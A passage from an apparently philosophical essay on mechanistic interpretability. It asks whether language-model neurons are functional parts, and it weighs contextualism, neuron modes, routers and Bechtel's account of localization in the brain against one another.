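That proviso only works if there is a limit on what counts as a context. If every sentence were its own context, any neuron would trivially have one function in each. The modes that Tigges and colleagues found are a better basis for defining contexts, because each neuron has few of them and they come from its connections with other components. Burnston allows such connections to help determine a part's function. A router provides a still stronger basis, since it physically sorts tokens into contexts before the neurons process them. If a neuron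 is selective only among the tokens it receives, that counts against its having a fixed meaning but not against its being a part.

Contextualism has a harder time explaining a neuron that serves two functions at once. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A news report about a tornado in Colorado might belong to both contexts. An experimenter could compare the neuron's activation on such a report with its activations on matched texts that mention only the state or only a tornado. If the activation on the report equals the sum of the other two, one can still say how much the neuron does in each mode. If it doesn't, the neuron performs an integrated operation on that report, even if its two modes are easy to separate everywhere else.

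Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* (2012) discusses a similar problem for brain regions. Some critics of localization hold that every component of the brain contributes to every behaviour. Bechtel replies that regions do specialize, but what a region does can vary substantially with its interactions, so we have to describe it partly by its place in the network. This view keeps localization but gives up the clean match between parts and operations that Simon's nearly decomposable systems suggest.

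Bechtel's model is a *small-world network*, in which neighbouring units are densely connected and a few long-range connections keep the path between any two units short. The dense clusters can specialize while activity elsewhere modulates them. A language model's wiring does not by itself create such clusters, because a neuron can in principle affect every neuron in later layers through the residual stream. Its specialization must come from the strengths of the connections and from which neurons are active together.

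Bechtel also says that specialized parts more often arise when a uniform region differentiates than when evolution joins finished components. This describes trained networks better than Simon's account of assembly from stable parts. For example, Cammarata's broad car neuron gives way to neurons for specific cars in larger networks.

The analogy is weaker for feedback, which is one of Bechtel's main reasons for thinking that brain regions are integrated. The brain has about as many backward connections between its supposed stages of processing as forward ones, and its regions are active even without input. Information passes through a language model's layers in one direction while it processes a token, so a neuron can't change the earlier neurons that activated it. The neuron's function may depend on context, but an experimenter can hold that context fixed more easily than in a brain.

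Bechtel contrasts localization with the psychologist Karl Lashley's view that the brain's association areas followed a principle of "mass action", in which impairment depends on how much cortex is removed, not which part. The facts that Shone and Dunlap studied somewhat fit this pattern, because disrupting one usually requires changing many neurons. But if each of those neurons supplies a different related concept, removing different groups should cause different errors, contrary to mass action.
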